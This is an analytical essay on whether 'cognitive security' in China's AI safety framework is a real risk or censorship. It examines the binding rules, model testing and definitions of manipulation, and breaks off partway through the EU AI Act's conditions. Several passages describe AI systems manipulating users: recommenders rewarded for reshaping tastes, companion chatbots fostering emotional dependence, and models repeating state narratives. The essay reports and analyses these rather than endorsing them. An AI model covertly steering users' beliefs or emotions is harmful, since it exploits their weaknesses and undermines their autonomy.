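# Is "cognitive security" a legitimate AI safety risk, as China's framework holds?

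## What China's AI safety documents say about cognitive risk

Cognitive security means protecting people's beliefs and judgement from hostile or hidden influence. The idea entered the international debate on AI safety partly through China's AI Safety Governance Framework, a guidance document that National Technical Committee 260 on Cybersecurity (TC260) first published in September 2024 and revised in 2025 and 2026. TC260 lists "cognitive risks", meaning harm that AI does to what people know, think or value, alongside software flaws, cyberattacks and help with building weapons. Some readers see this as a reasonable response to a problem that also worries Western AI companies and the European Union, while others see it as censorship presented as safety. To judge between these views, it helps to distinguish what the guidance says from the rules that Chinese companies must obey.

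Part of the difficulty is that the Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both "safety", protection from accidents, and "security", protection from deliberate attack. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) points out that the word therefore covers the extreme risks that English speakers associate with AI safety as well as the cybersecurity of models and the control of politically sensitive content. TC260 gave its *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024) an English title containing "security", but translators at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) changed this to "safety" because most of the text concerns accidents and unforeseen problems. The official English version of the Framework translates *anquan* as "safety" in the title but as "security" in the body, in "national security"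 and "ideological security". A list of *anquan* risks can naturally include both bioweapons and propaganda in Chinese, but calling the same list "AI safety" in English makes a stronger claim, because "safety" has a narrower meaning.

TC260 works under the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, which guided the project. Sheehan and Singer describe a broad group of contributors, including research laboratories, universities and companies such as Alibaba and Huawei. The Framework is not binding. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* compares it to a toolbox and describes it as preparation for later rules. Follow-up work can come quickly. Within four months of version 1.0, TC260 had drafted a plan of the technical standards needed to implement it.

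### The three versions of the Framework

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) separates risks inherent in the technology from risks in its use, and puts "cognitive risks" in the second group. The official English text names two cognitive risks but does not contain the phrase "cognitive security".

One risk is that AI will worsen "information cocoons", the narrow range of content that people see when a system tailors it to their tastes. TC260 describes how a service collects information about its users, works out their needs, intentions, preferences and habits, and then feeds them matching material. It sets no threshold for when ordinary personalisation becomes a cocoon.

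The other is the use of AI in "cognitive warfare", organised efforts to change how an opponent's people or leaders think. This entry is much more mixed. It covers fake news, images, audio and video; the spread of terrorist and extremist content; interference in other countries' internal affairs, social systems and social order; and social media bots that gain "discourse power and agenda-setting power in cyberspace". A Western election official would recognise the fake videos and the bots as threats, but "social order" and the shaping of "public values", which TC260 also mentions here, are looser ideas. Bots involve concealment, but the harm TC260 describes is the influence itself, and the wording doesn't require the message to be false.

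"Ideological security", which in Chinese policy means protecting the official ideology and political system from challenge, appears a few pages from the passage on cognitive risk, in an item on "information and content safety", which groups it with false information, discrimination, privacy leaks and threats to life and property. Critics who quote the phrase as TC260's definition of cognitive risk are therefore misreading the document. TC260 also discusses beliefs under ethical risks, where it worries that AI will transform "traditional views on employment, fertility, and education" and so unsettle the social order. This worry is about people changing their minds without anyone manipulating them.

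TC260 proposes three technical countermeasures to cognitive risks:

- Identify unexpected, untruthful and inaccurate outputs by technical means, and regulate them according to law.
- Take strict measures against the abuse of systems that mine users' queries to profile their identity, preferences and "personal mindset".
- Step up research on testing technologies for AI-generated content, so as to prevent and detect cognitive warfare.

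A table at the end of the document matches information cocoons with only the limit on profiling, and cognitive warfare with all three measures. The limit on profiling would fit easily into a European privacy law. The measure on untruthful outputs depends on what "according to law" means, and Chinese law prohibits a good deal of political speech. None of the three calls for developers to measure whether a system changes anyone's beliefs.

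Version 2.0, published in September 2025, added a third category for AI's wider effects on society and the environment, along with five levels of risk, according to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, a summary by a European standards project in China. The most important addition for beliefs and behaviour is emotional dependence. Jiang (2025), in *Framework seeks to keep AI in line*, quotes the drafters' concern that users can become emotionally dependent on products built for human-like interaction, and that this dependence then affects their behaviour. Sheehan and Singer also found a warning that relying on AI tools could erode people's ability to independently learn, do research and create.

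These harms differ in kind from cognitive warfare. A companion chatbot can make people dependent on it without any foreign enemy being involved, and the harm falls on the user rather than the state. Wang Yingchun of the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, whom Jiang cites, similarly saw the new category as going beyond familiar topics such as "harmful content" and "cognitive confrontation". The new category did not replace those topics. Sheehan and Singer write of the Communist Party's "unwavering focus" on content risks alongside the new material, and the concern about changing views on work, childbirth and education stayed in the text.

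The preface to TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (September 2026) is mostly about AI agents that carry out tasks, automated cyberattacks, and systems that improve themselves faster than people can foresee, rather than cognitive risk. Version 1.0 listed information content first among the risks of using AI, while version 3.0 starts with agents, robots and attacks on networks. The new order is not evidence that TC260 cares less about content, which binding rules govern in any case.

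Manipulation does appear in 3.0, in the part on robots. For machines that provide companionship or nursing care, TC260 lists the risks of users mistaking what they are dealing with, breaches of bodily boundaries, and "emotional dependence and manipulation" (情感依赖与操纵). The possible results include psychological harm. Here a product manipulates a particular person, and recognizing that risk requires no political view. TC260 also warns, in an entry on training data, that false or biased material can affect the alignment of a model's values and lead it to produce illegal information. This entry is more ambiguous, because alignment researchers elsewhere use almost the same vocabulary, but what counts as illegal information depends on the country.

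### What the binding rules require

The main binding text is the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, which the CAC and six other Chinese central government bodies issued in July 2023 and which took effect that August. It applies to services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public in mainland China, but not to research or internal use.

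Article 4 opens with the duty to uphold "Core Socialist Values", the party-state's official list of national, social and personal virtues. The same clause bans content that incites subversion or separatism, harms the nation's image, promotes terrorism or ethnic hatred, or is obscene, violent, or "fake and harmful". Other clauses cover discrimination, intellectual property, privacy and people's physical and mental well-being. Providers must also keep minors from relying too much on their services or becoming addicted to them. When providers find illegal content, they must stop generating it, correct the model through further training, and report to the authorities.

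The word "cognitive" does not occur in the Interim Measures. The duties they impose concern what a system produces, and only the clause on minors comes close to regulating its effect on a user's mind. This fits Sheehan and Singer's judgement that controlling politically sensitive content has been the main driver of China's binding AI rules, with data privacy, discrimination and jobs as secondary concerns.

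The rules take practical effect through Article 17, which requires a service with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization" to undergo a security assessment and file its algorithms with the regulator. In February 2024 TC260 published the *Basic Safety Requirements* to show providers how to assess themselves for that filing. *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a national standard with much the same structure from the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China, took effect on November 1, 2025. Its number, GB/T 45654-2025, marks it as a recommended standard, so its force comes mainly from its role in filing, testing and evaluation.

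The standard lists 31 risks in five groups. Eight are violations of socialist core values and closely follow the opening clause of Article 4. Nine are forms of discrimination, five are commercial violations such as infringing copyright, and seven are violations of other people's rights, including harm to their physical or mental health. The remaining two, inaccuracy and unreliability, apply to sensitive uses such as medical advice. CSET's introduction to the 2024 version fairly distinguishes the many risks that are widely recognized internationally from the guidance on questions about China's political system and history, which reflects a tightly censored internet.

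An assessment begins before training. The provider samples each data source and must reject any with more than 5% "illegal and unhealthy" content, which mostly means content under one of the first 29 risks. The provider then filters the remaining data. It also builds a library of at least 10,000 keywords, with at least 200 for each of the eight core-values risks and 100 for each kind of discrimination, and updates it weekly.

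The main bank holds at least 2,000 questions covering all 31 risks, and the provider refreshes it every month. Each core-values or discrimination risk needs at least 50 questions, and each of the others needs at least 20. These minimums total 1,130, so the provider decides how to distribute the rest. Two smaller banks test whether the model refuses when it should and answers when it should.

| Check | Smallest question bank | Smallest sample | Pass mark |
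|---|---|---|---|
| Training data, by hand | none | 4,000 items per type of data | 96% acceptable |
| Training data, by software | none | 10% of the data | 98% acceptable |
| Model's answers, by hand and again by software | 2,000 | 1,000 each time | 90% free of all 31 risks |
| Questions to refuse | 500 | 300 | at least 95% refused |
| Questions to answer | 500 | 300 | at most 5% refused |

The pass marks are averages over the whole sample, so by the published numbers alone, a model could fail every question on inciting subversion, the most political item in the list, and still pass both tests. Suppose a provider includes only the minimum of 50 such questions in a bank of 2,000. A random draw of 1,000 would contain about 25 of them, and a model that got them all wrong could still score 97.5%. In the refusal test, the minimum of 20 questions in 500 comes to about 12 in a draw of 300, where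 15 failures are allowed. The pass marks are minimum standards for companies' own assessments, and they are little guide to how strictly officials judge a filing.

The standard's bank of questions that a model must answer has to cover China's political system, beliefs, national image, history and "heroic martyrs", as well as neutral subjects such as geography. The drafters evidently wanted to stop companies from having their chatbots refuse all questions about China, and a model that only stayed silent on politics would fail. But the answers still have to avoid the 31 risks, including harm to the national image, and the standard tells providers to bring output closer to "common scientific knowledge and mainstream perception".

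The 31 risks do not include information cocoons, cognitive warfare or emotional manipulation, although false information and harm to mental health, which are listed, overlap with the last two. Every test checks whether a piece of text, an image or a recording contains prohibited content. A model that used flattery or a detailed profile of the user to change that person's mind would therefore pass if it never produced such content.

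### The 2026 rules on human-like AI

China began to fill part of that gap with its Interim Measures for the Management of Anthropomorphic AI Interactive Services. The CAC published a draft on December 27, 2025, and issued the final rules with four other departments on April 10, 2026. They took effect on July 15. Fudan University's *Using Institutional Safeguards to Prevent the Risks of Artificial Intimacy* (2026) lists users' emotional dependence, along with cybersecurity and information security, as one of the growing risks that led to the rules.

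The draft covered AI services that imitate human personality, ways of thinking and styles of communication in order to interact emotionally with the public. In *《人工智能拟人化互动服务管理暂行办法（征求意见稿）》速评*, a commentary from the Chinese law firm Han Kun, 贾 and 龙 (2026) identify emotional interaction as the key element of that definition. The Irish law firm William Fry, in *China's Draft Framework for Emotionally Interactive AI*, saw the draft as a departure from earlier Chinese rules because it treated psychological harm and emotional dependency as primary safety issues and placed design obligations on providers. In another Han Kun commentary, *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界*, 段, 王 and colleagues (2026) identify the central risk in the final version as "anthropomorphic inducement" (拟人化诱导), in which a system leads people on by seeming human. They describe regulators as looking beyond whether content complies with the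 rules to how it affects psychology, behaviour and social relationships.

These limits on emotional influence are separate from the limits on political content, and a companion chatbot is subject to both. Because it generates text or speech for the public, the 2023 Interim Measures already require its provider to uphold core socialist values. The 2026 rules also regulate the chatbot's relationship with its users. A country with free political speech could adopt the limits on emotional influence without the limits on political content.

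The separation is less clear in the reasoning behind the rules. In *价值嵌入与程序防御*, 辛 (2026) compares the Chinese draft with laws in New York and California and finds that the American laws treat AI as a neutral tool, let users shape their artificial relationships, and intervene mainly against extremes such as suicide and self-harm. The Chinese draft starts from the user's vulnerability and aims to build social values into the design, which requires some official idea of a healthy relationship. In *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, 董 and 汪 (2026) argue that the final rules also need better definitions of their core concepts and rely on too simple a standard for deciding who counts as vulnerable.

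### The English term and China's international language

"Cognitive security", in the sense used here, was in use in the United States years before the Framework. In 2017 Rand Waltzman, a researcher at the RAND Corporation, gave the US Senate testimony titled "The Weaponization of Information: The Need for Cognitive Security". The concern was foreign influence campaigns against an open society. Chinese researchers later adopted the English phrase. *On challenges of AI to cognitive security and safety* (2023), by researchers at a state research centre in Zhengzhou and at Fudan University, uses both English translations of *anquan*, "security" and "safety", in its title. Chinese censors therefore did not invent the English phrase, but a Chinese regulator might use it to protect something other than an open society.

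In October 2023 Xi Jinping put forward the Global AI Governance Initiative. CAICT's *人工智能风险治理报告* (2024), a report from a Chinese state research institute, summarises the Initiative's message on risk as a call to make AI safer, more reliable, more controllable and fairer. The Initiative also opposes using AI to manipulate public opinion, spread disinformation, intervene in other countries' internal affairs, social systems and social order, or endanger their sovereignty. TC260, which wrote version 1.0 of the Framework to implement the Initiative, repeated much of that wording a year later under "cognitive warfare". That entry reads so differently from the one on information cocoons because it came from a statement about how states should treat each other. It protects a country's political order at least as much as anyone's ability to think for themselves.

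The statements of July 2026 have a different emphasis. At a conference in Shanghai, Chinese ministries published an action plan on AI cooperation, a day after an agreement was signed to found a World AI Cooperation Organization based in the city. According to a Chinese industry digest, 工业控制系统信息安全技术国家工程研究中心's *网信产业动态周报* (2026), the organisation aims for AI to develop in a beneficial, safe and fair way, and the plan's eight headings range from data, computing power and open-source software to training and common standards. None of the headings mentions public opinion or disinformation. The closest are "cooperation on safety governance", where the word for safety is again *anquan*, and "AI for good".

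## Why some see a real danger and others see censorship

Chinese writers on cognitive security usually begin with psychology. People take mental shortcuts, and anyone who understands the shortcuts can exploit them. Few Western researchers would dispute that. Disagreement begins over whose beliefs need protecting, and from what. Some of the Chinese writers want protection from deception, some from threats to political stability, and many from both.

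### Deception and stability in Chinese research

The most technical account is *On challenges of AI to cognitive security and safety*, the 2023 paper from Zhengzhou and Fudan. Huang Ruiyang and colleagues sort claims into those a person believes, doubts or has never encountered. Someone who hears that an object is red may doubt it, believe it after seeing the object, then doubt it again after learning that a red lamp may have been shining on it. An attacker publishes chosen information to move claims from one category to another. The model doesn't require that information to be false (the remark about the lamp might well be true), so it fits honest argument and deception equally well.

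The dangers on their list are more specific and include deepfakes, targeted content that radicalises people, and a reliance on AI that wears down critical thinking. Any government could worry about these, whatever its politics. The proposed defence is harder to separate from politics. Huang and colleagues want to build "mimicry agents", AI-run accounts that repost, comment and debate like humans and produce material "aligned with mainstream values". Groups of these accounts would push information to chosen audiences, with some leading and others following or acting as "roadblock agents". One stated purpose is "showing strength and pressure build-up". A year later, TC260 listed something very similar, social media bots with agenda-setting power, as a tool of cognitive warfare.

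Jia Zifang and Wang Dong (2025), in *生成式人工智能对国际安全的影响* ("The Impact of Generative AI on International Security"), borrow NATO's definition of cognitive warfare, which covers protecting people's thinking as well as influencing or disrupting it. Their main argument is about the volume of propaganda AI can produce. When people wrote all of it, planners had a limited number of messages and could rarely tell beforehand which would work. A language model can cheaply produce thousands of variants. Audiences pass on the few that appeal to them and ignore the rest, much as natural selection keeps useful mutations, so planners no longer need to know in advance what persuades anyone. Jia and Wang also expect lasting "information pollution", as false or worthless text fills the web and AI tools then draw on it.

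To show how little effort false news takes, Jia and Wang had the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 write ten short reports about scientists finding alien life, with invented institutions and interviews. The model marked the reports as fictional, which Jia and Wang attribute to their promise in the prompt not to publish them. The exercise had no readers, so it is evidence that false news is easy to make, but not that it persuades people.

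In their political examples, they dismiss reports of forced labour in China as lies and count Western descriptions of Russia as an "aggressor" in Ukraine as a cognitive warfare operation. A footnote gives "the United States is a democratic country" as an example of a message instilled by repetition. A reader could accept their whole account of how AI floods an audience with falsehoods and still reject most of their judgements about which statements are false.

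*认知域的智能博弈* (2026), by He Ganrui and Li Yongnan of the People's Public Security University in Beijing, puts political stability first. It describes a "risk spiral" in which disorder in the mainstream narrative splits the social consensus, the government responds too slowly, and the disorder gets worse. A true story could set off that spiral as easily as a false one.

Dong Ting of Tsinghua University leaves ideology almost entirely aside. In *AI虚假信息领域的中美合作可能* (2026), an essay on possible US-China cooperation against AI disinformation, Dong starts from the fact that a forged video can stir up a diplomatic crisis within hours, while a forensic examination takes days or weeks. Dong's model is the Cold War hotline. During the Cuban missile crisis, decoding one key letter from Khrushchev to Kennedy took nearly twelve hours. The direct line that followed in 1963 settled no dispute, but it gave leaders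 time before they had to react. Dong proposes that the two governments:

- consult each other for a few hours before responding to a major incident that involves AI-generated content;
- make their labels for the origin of AI content compatible, so that each side can trace the other's;
- publish more of their official records in a form that chatbots can find and cite.

Consultation and shared labels address ordinary deception and require no agreement about politics. The plan for official records is more worrying because each government would decide which of its own papers count as authoritative. Dong's wish for a channel may have partly come true. *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (Lee, 2026) reports that Washington and Beijing agreed in September 2026 on a channel for "SI incidents" (SI stands for superintelligence), though it is unclear whether a forged video of a collision at sea would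 qualify.

Foreigners can read about Chinese AI safety in English through Concordia AI, which Ng's *AI Policy in China* describes as a Beijing-based social enterprise focused on AI safety and governance. The headlines of its *AI Safety in China* newsletter from May to October 2026 feature loss of control, biological risks, cyberattacks and open-weight models. None mentions cognitive warfare or ideology, though emotional harm does appear, as in *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*. Concordia AI does not exaggerate how much Chinese institutions worry about extreme risks. Issue 24 of the newsletter reports that a major state-affiliated think tank acknowledges the risk of losing control of human-level AI but ranks it as a medium-to-low priority because it is unlikely in the near term. But a reader who skims the headlines will think China's safety agenda is much closer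 to the West's than its binding rules are.

### Belief as a military target

Some of the best evidence that the danger is real comes from China's own armed forces. Chinese military writers use the term "cognitive domain operations" (认知域作战) for efforts to change how an opponent thinks. The US Defense Department's annual reports on Chinese military power describe these operations as combining psychological warfare with cyber operations. The department expects the People's Liberation Army to use them to discourage the United States from joining a war, or to polarise a foreign society. In *认知安全*, Liang Xiaobo (2024), of the Chinese military's National University of Defense Technology, calls cognitive security a cornerstone of national security and describes attackers' methods so that defenders can recognise them. Liang's keywords also include "cognitive deterrence", which a state directs at others.

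Taiwan is a main target of Chinese influence campaigns, and its officials use much the same vocabulary as Beijing's. Its National Security Bureau counted more than 45,000 fake accounts and about 2.3 million "controversial" messages from these campaigns in 2025, up from about 2.2 million messages in 2024. It reports that the campaigns use AI to produce text, images and video. The message count calls for some caution, because "controversial" is broader than "false" and an intelligence agency decides what qualifies. The bureau also has no comparable figure for how many people the campaigns persuaded.

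Before Taiwan's presidential election in January 2024, an anonymous 300-page e-book of allegations about President Tsai Ing-wen appeared online. AI-generated presenters then read from it in videos across social media. Tim Niven of Doublethink Lab, a Taiwanese civil society group that tracks Chinese influence campaigns, concluded that the book had served as their script. The presenters were fake and whoever was behind them stayed hidden, so one can call this deception without taking a view on Tsai's politics.

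Taiwan's remedies differ from Beijing's mainly in what they target. The Anti-Infiltration Act of 2020 punishes people who campaign, lobby or donate on the instructions or with the money of a hostile foreign power. Under election laws amended in 2023, a candidate who appears in a deepfake can have the police examine it, and platforms must then remove it within two days. Taiwan leaves much of the rest to volunteer and non-profit fact-checkers. Chatbot companies do not have to show the government that their products uphold official values before releasing them to the public. The government drafted a broader law on online platforms in 2022 but shelved it after critics attacked it as a threat to free speech.

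A democracy under real threat can slide from punishing deception to punishing opinion. In March 2025 Taiwan revoked the residence permit of a Chinese-born influencer known as Yaya, who had posted videos in favour of unification by force. She had argued for it openly, so the government was punishing an opinion. Taiwanese scholars and activists could at least object in public, and many did.

### How far the critics go

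China-watchers disagree mostly about how much the political content discredits the rest. Sheehan and Singer see control of sensitive content as the main driver of the binding rules, but they still take the Framework's other risks seriously. One of their reasons is its audience. TC260 released version 2.0 during China's Cybersecurity Week, a domestic event, rather than waiting a week for the UN General Assembly, where China launched a different AI initiative. Version 1.0 had also led quickly to domestic standards. A government would not treat a text this way if it were meant mainly to reassure foreigners. Sheehan and Singer add that the party has its own reason to fear an AI that escapes human control, because such an AI would also escape the party's control.

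Chinese scientists were also interested in such risks before the Framework. In 2021, Wen Gao, the director of a major Chinese AI laboratory, co-wrote a paper on machines that improve themselves until they far surpass human abilities (Carnegie Endowment, 2024). That paper is hard to interpret as preparation for censorship.

Alex Colville thinks this kind of reading is too generous. Colville's *How China Sees AI Safety* (China Media Project, 2025) examines a safety pledge that 17 Chinese companies signed in December 2024. Singer had taken the pledge as a sign of "surprising consensus" with Western developers. Ten of the 17 companies had also contributed to the national standard, whose list of 31 risks begins with violations of core socialist values. Colville infers that the companies meant much the same thing by "safety" in the pledge and the standard.

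Colville also points to a set of sample test questions, marketed as a supplement to the standard and partly written by a body that helped draft the standard. The questions give specific meanings to the standard's vague headings. Advocating human rights can count as a threat to state power, and Taiwan's democratisation can count as "undermining national unity". Academic research or public art may count as extremism. The questions are not law, but a company preparing to file its model would be unwise to ignore them.

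Colville turns the safety argument against the Framework. Western writers on catastrophic AI risk have long worried that authoritarian governments will use AI to "manipulate information flows and carefully shape public opinion", a phrase Colville takes from the AI safety strategist Benjamin Hilton. On that view, a chatbot trained to repeat the party's account of Xinjiang is itself a cognitive risk, and a rule requiring such training creates the kind of harm the Framework is supposed to prevent. Yaqiu Wang (2026) adds in *PRC State-centric AI Governance Weakens Protection of Rights* that the built-in controls can spread as other countries adopt Chinese models.

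This is a strong objection to the content rules, but a weaker argument that the safety language is only a cover. To support that claim, Colville would have to show that Chinese regulators don't care about bioweapons or dependent teenagers and mention them only for appearance's sake, and he offers little evidence of this. Ten companies can want to prevent catastrophes and also do what the censors require. It is more defensible to say that using a single word and a single set of tests for everything on the list makes political control look as respectable as the other items.

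### What tests of Chinese models found

Colville informally tested three Chinese chatbots by asking them, in English, for Uyghur cultural preservation exchange programmes. DeepSeek's and Zhipu's models answered with stock statements about the government's care for minority cultures and named no programmes. Alibaba's Qwen named some and also described the government's own efforts. Three answers are only anecdotal evidence, but larger studies have had similar results.

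The political scientists Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu put 145 questions about Chinese politics to Chinese and foreign models, in Chinese and in English, and published the results in *PNAS Nexus* in 2026. DeepSeek and Baidu's Ernie Bot refused about a third of the questions, while OpenAI's GPT models and Meta's Llama refused only a few per cent. The country a model came from mattered more than the language of the question, so censored Chinese-language training data is unlikely to be the only cause. Developers' choices, presumably made with the regulator in mind, are probably a better explanation for much of the gap.

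A refusal at least lets the user see that something is missing. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government testing body, examined misleading answers. In September 2025 it reported that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many "inaccurate and misleading" Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models it compared them with. CAISI belongs to a government that competes with China, and it chose which narratives to count, so its ratio deserves less weight than Pan and Xu's refusal rates, which don't depend on anyone's judgment of what is true.

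Chinese researchers have run a similar test on an American model. Jia and Wang describe a 2024 experiment in which Zeng Qinghuai and Mao Weizhun gave ChatGPT outlines of 173 American foreign policy actions since 1950, including sanctions, UN vetoes, covert operations and wars, and asked it to summarise each one and explain the motives. Zeng and Mao then compared the emotional tone of its answers with that of texts about the real events. ChatGPT made the actions look more legitimate and America's opponents look worse. Asking about motives invites the justifications that the US government gave at the time, which would push the results in that direction. Still, some American slant in an American model is quite plausible. Unlike in the Chinese case, no American law required OpenAI to produce it.

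### Whether Washington does the same

Beijing's defenders can reply that Washington also tells AI companies which political views their models may express. In July 2025 President Trump signed an order, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", that allows federal agencies to buy only language models that are "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral. It names diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of the dogma that models must not favour. Lu Chuanying of Tongji University, in the same Tsinghua collection as Dong, mentions the order in passing as one of several measures to keep America's technological lead.

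The reply has some force, because a government that singles out one side's ideas in its definition of neutrality is making a political judgement. The White House's AI Action Plan, published the same day, also directed the national standards institute to remove references to misinformation from its framework for managing AI risk, and directed CAISI to check Chinese models for Communist Party talking points and censorship. So the American government dropped its general concern about false information but still treated a rival's propaganda as a concern.

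But the order works through federal purchasing. The Office of Management and Budget told agencies in December 2025 how to apply it and gave them until March 2026 to update their procurement policies. Vendors show compliance largely through documents, such as descriptions of the model and its acceptable uses, and must give users a way to report bad answers. A vendor that breaks the terms can lose the contract and have to pay for removing its product. In China, a provider must test its model against thousands of questions, most of them on subjects the state has chosen, and file the results before it may offer the model to the public.

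An American company that dislikes the federal terms can turn down the contract and keep selling the same model to everyone else. But government work is lucrative and maintaining a separate version costs money, so the company may accept the terms, which could then shape what ordinary users get. A Chinese company with a public chatbot has no similar way to avoid its government's rules.

American officials have also pressured companies over what their chatbots tell the public. In July 2025 Missouri's attorney general, Andrew Bailey, demanded information from Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta after chatbots ranked Trump last among recent presidents on antisemitism. Bailey relied on consumer protection law, treating an unflattering opinion as a possible deception of customers. The companies could contest the demand in court on First Amendment grounds.

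## Whether manipulation can be defined without judging political opinions

Missouri's attorney general objected to chatbots' opinions of Trump by treating them as possible deception. Any government that regulates AI's influence on beliefs could use the word "manipulation" in the same way. The case for thinking that a safety rule can avoid this goes as follows:

1. A safety category should identify a harm without ruling on which political views are right.
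2. What makes influence manipulative is the method, not the opinion it conveys.
3. So manipulation can be a safety category.
4. Ideological security cannot, because by definition it protects one set of political views.

Manipulation could pass this test and still be too rare or too weak to deserve much attention. A government might have reasons to care about ideological security, but it would have to defend that concern on other grounds, such as public order. Most of the philosophical dispute is about whether method alone can define manipulation.

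### Hidden influence and its rivals

*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as intentionally and covertly influencing people's decisions by exploiting weaknesses in how they decide. The influence is covert if people aren't aware of it and couldn't easily become aware of it. Persuasion offers people reasons and coercion takes away their options, but both happen openly. Lying can be a form of manipulation. For example, someone who wants their partner to clean the house might falsely say that the partner's mother is coming to visit. But people can also be manipulated without being lied to. In 2017 an Australian newspaper reported that Facebook could tell when teenage users felt insecure. Facebook said it had never used this to target adverts at them, but did not deny that it could.

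This definition leaves out what the target ends up believing. A campaign that secretly profiles anxious voters and sends each one the most frightening message manipulates them, whichever party it supports. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) similarly defines AI manipulation as covertly steering a user towards an objective the user cannot see.

However, some manipulation is open. The philosopher Michael Klenk, in *(Online) Manipulation*, borrows the case of a father who tells his daughter that her parents will be sick with fear if she visits New York. She feels guilty and cancels the trip, although she can see what he is doing. Klenk also imagines Marianne, a moderate Republican who knows that the radicals she follows on Twitter want to provoke her emotionally, but they still make her angrier at the left.

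Susser and colleagues suspect that open guilt-tripping is usually a failed attempt at hidden manipulation, because people can take account of an influence they know about. This is plausible for a car buyer who notices the salesman's appeal to pride and ignores it, but less so for Marianne, who knows about the influence and gets angry anyway.

Klenk instead defines manipulation as "careless" influence. Manipulators want someone to do, think or feel something, and choose a method without caring whether it reveals any reasons to do so. Klenk says in *Rethinking Manipulation* that "indifference" is a better word, since many manipulators plan their schemes with great care. This definition is also politically neutral, but it is very broad. It covers parents who coax small children, and would presumably cover most campaign slogans and much patriotic education. Klenk can accept this because he doesn't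 treat manipulation as wrong by definition. A regulator who used his definition would need a further condition, most obviously harm, to pick out the cases worth banning.

Robert Noggle's survey *The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018, with a major revision in 2026) describes three main families of theory, which define manipulation as bypassing reason, as trickery, or as pressure short of coercion. Each has trouble accounting for some familiar tactic, and a few philosophers doubt that any exact definition exists. Cass Sunstein thinks an approximate definition would be enough for a legal right against certain forms of manipulation.

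Trickery theories carry the most political risk. They define manipulation as getting someone to adopt a faulty belief, desire or emotion, but they differ on whose standard determines what is faulty. If it is the manipulator's own, then people who spread a rumour they know to be false are manipulating, and nobody has to judge their politics. If the standard is objective, someone has to decide what citizens ought to feel. An official who thinks anger at the government is never appropriate could then call any criticism that provokes it manipulation.

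Noggle also reports a warning from the writer Sarah Skwire, who thinks two economists called certain sales practices manipulative because they found the customers' choices too irrational to explain otherwise. A government can reason the same way about dissent, assuming that no sensible person would oppose it and concluding that someone must have manipulated those who do.

### Four marks of manipulation by AI

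Most of these theories have a human manipulator in mind, but an AI system might learn to manipulate without anyone wanting it to. For such cases Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, propose four marks:

- **Incentives.** Training rewards the system for changing people. A recommender that earns reward from clicks over many weeks, for example, may do better by making its users' tastes more predictable. In a diagram of causes, the incentive exists when a path runs from the system's action through the user's state of mind to its reward.
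- **Intent.** The system acts as if it were planning how its behaviour serves some objective. This requires no claim that it is conscious, but it excludes behaviour that happens by chance.
- **Covertness.** The person is unaware of how the system is trying to change them.
- **Harm.** The influence leaves the person worse off than they would otherwise have been.

An engineer could look for incentives, intent and covertness without knowing anyone's politics, though none is easy to measure. Carroll and colleagues say, however, that deciding which changes in belief are harmful will be "politically fraught". One approach is to compare how users' beliefs changed with how they would have changed without the system. But they might have drifted left or right anyway, or become more polarised. It is also unclear whether "without the system" means a random feed, a chronological one, or no platform at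 all.

Defining manipulation without reference to harm doesn't work either. If it covers all intentional influence, it includes a maths tutor that orders exercises to help pupils learn. Carroll and colleagues suggest asking users what influence they want, for instance how much time they would like to spend on a platform next month. Users rather than the state would then set the standard, but some users' wishes are unwise, and platforms may have commercial reasons to ignore them.

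### Do "harm" and "weakness" smuggle politics back in?

A definition of manipulation therefore cannot be completely value-free. Calling a result harmful requires some idea of what is good for people, and saying that someone exploited a weakness requires some idea of sound judgement. But the argument only requires neutrality between political opinions. Losing one's savings to a scam is bad for supporters and opponents of any government. One can also establish that a person is a child, or recently bereaved, without knowing their political opinions.

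The definition of manipulation stops being neutral when the supposed harm is the opinion itself, as when TC260 worries that AI will change traditional views on childbirth. It also stops being neutral when the supposed weakness is openness to foreign ideas.

A useful check is to keep the method and reverse the message. If a network of fake accounts is manipulative when it attacks the Communist Party, it is also manipulative when it praises the party. By this check, the AI-run accounts that Huang and colleagues want to use to spread mainstream values are no less manipulative than the bots TC260 warns about.

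Reversing the message doesn't settle disputes about facts. A true statement can mislead, as when someone who wants to keep a friend off a plane talks only about recent crashes. Whether a historical account misleads through its choice of facts may depend on the politics in dispute. A regulator is less likely to judge political opinions if it sticks to questions that evidence can settle, such as whether a video is genuine or an account belongs to a real person.

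### Whether the state may protect stability

Another objection is that safety need not be politically neutral. Everyone benefits from living without riots and panics, and nobody can secure that alone, so social stability is a public good like flood defences. A rumour can start a massacre whether or not it is true. Liberal states ban incitement to violence even when the speaker has manipulated no one. A state that values order more highly might reasonably list threats to order as AI risks.

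The objection is right about violence and panic, which are harmful whatever the politics of the people who cause them. But a law against incitement can target speech that is likely to lead to violence without protecting the government's reputation. Ideological security also covers peaceful challenges, including ones that are open and true, and the officials who decide what threatens stability may be the ones who would lose office because of criticism. The claim that peaceful opposition to one-party rule is too dangerous to permit is a political theory, and people who reject it have no reason to accept it as part of AI safety.

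Stability might even justify manipulation in some cases. Noggle imagines an interrogator who manipulates a captured terrorist into revealing where a bomb is. This may be justified, but it is still manipulation. Conversely, an open and honest argument for a destabilising idea may be dangerous without being manipulative.

### How the EU defines it in law

Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act is an attempt to write a workable definition into law. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025, and a practice has to meet four conditions to fall under it:

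1. Someone places an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system deploys subliminal techniques "beyond a person's consciousness", or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones.
3. The aim or effect is to distort behaviour materially. The technique must appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, and so lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have taken.
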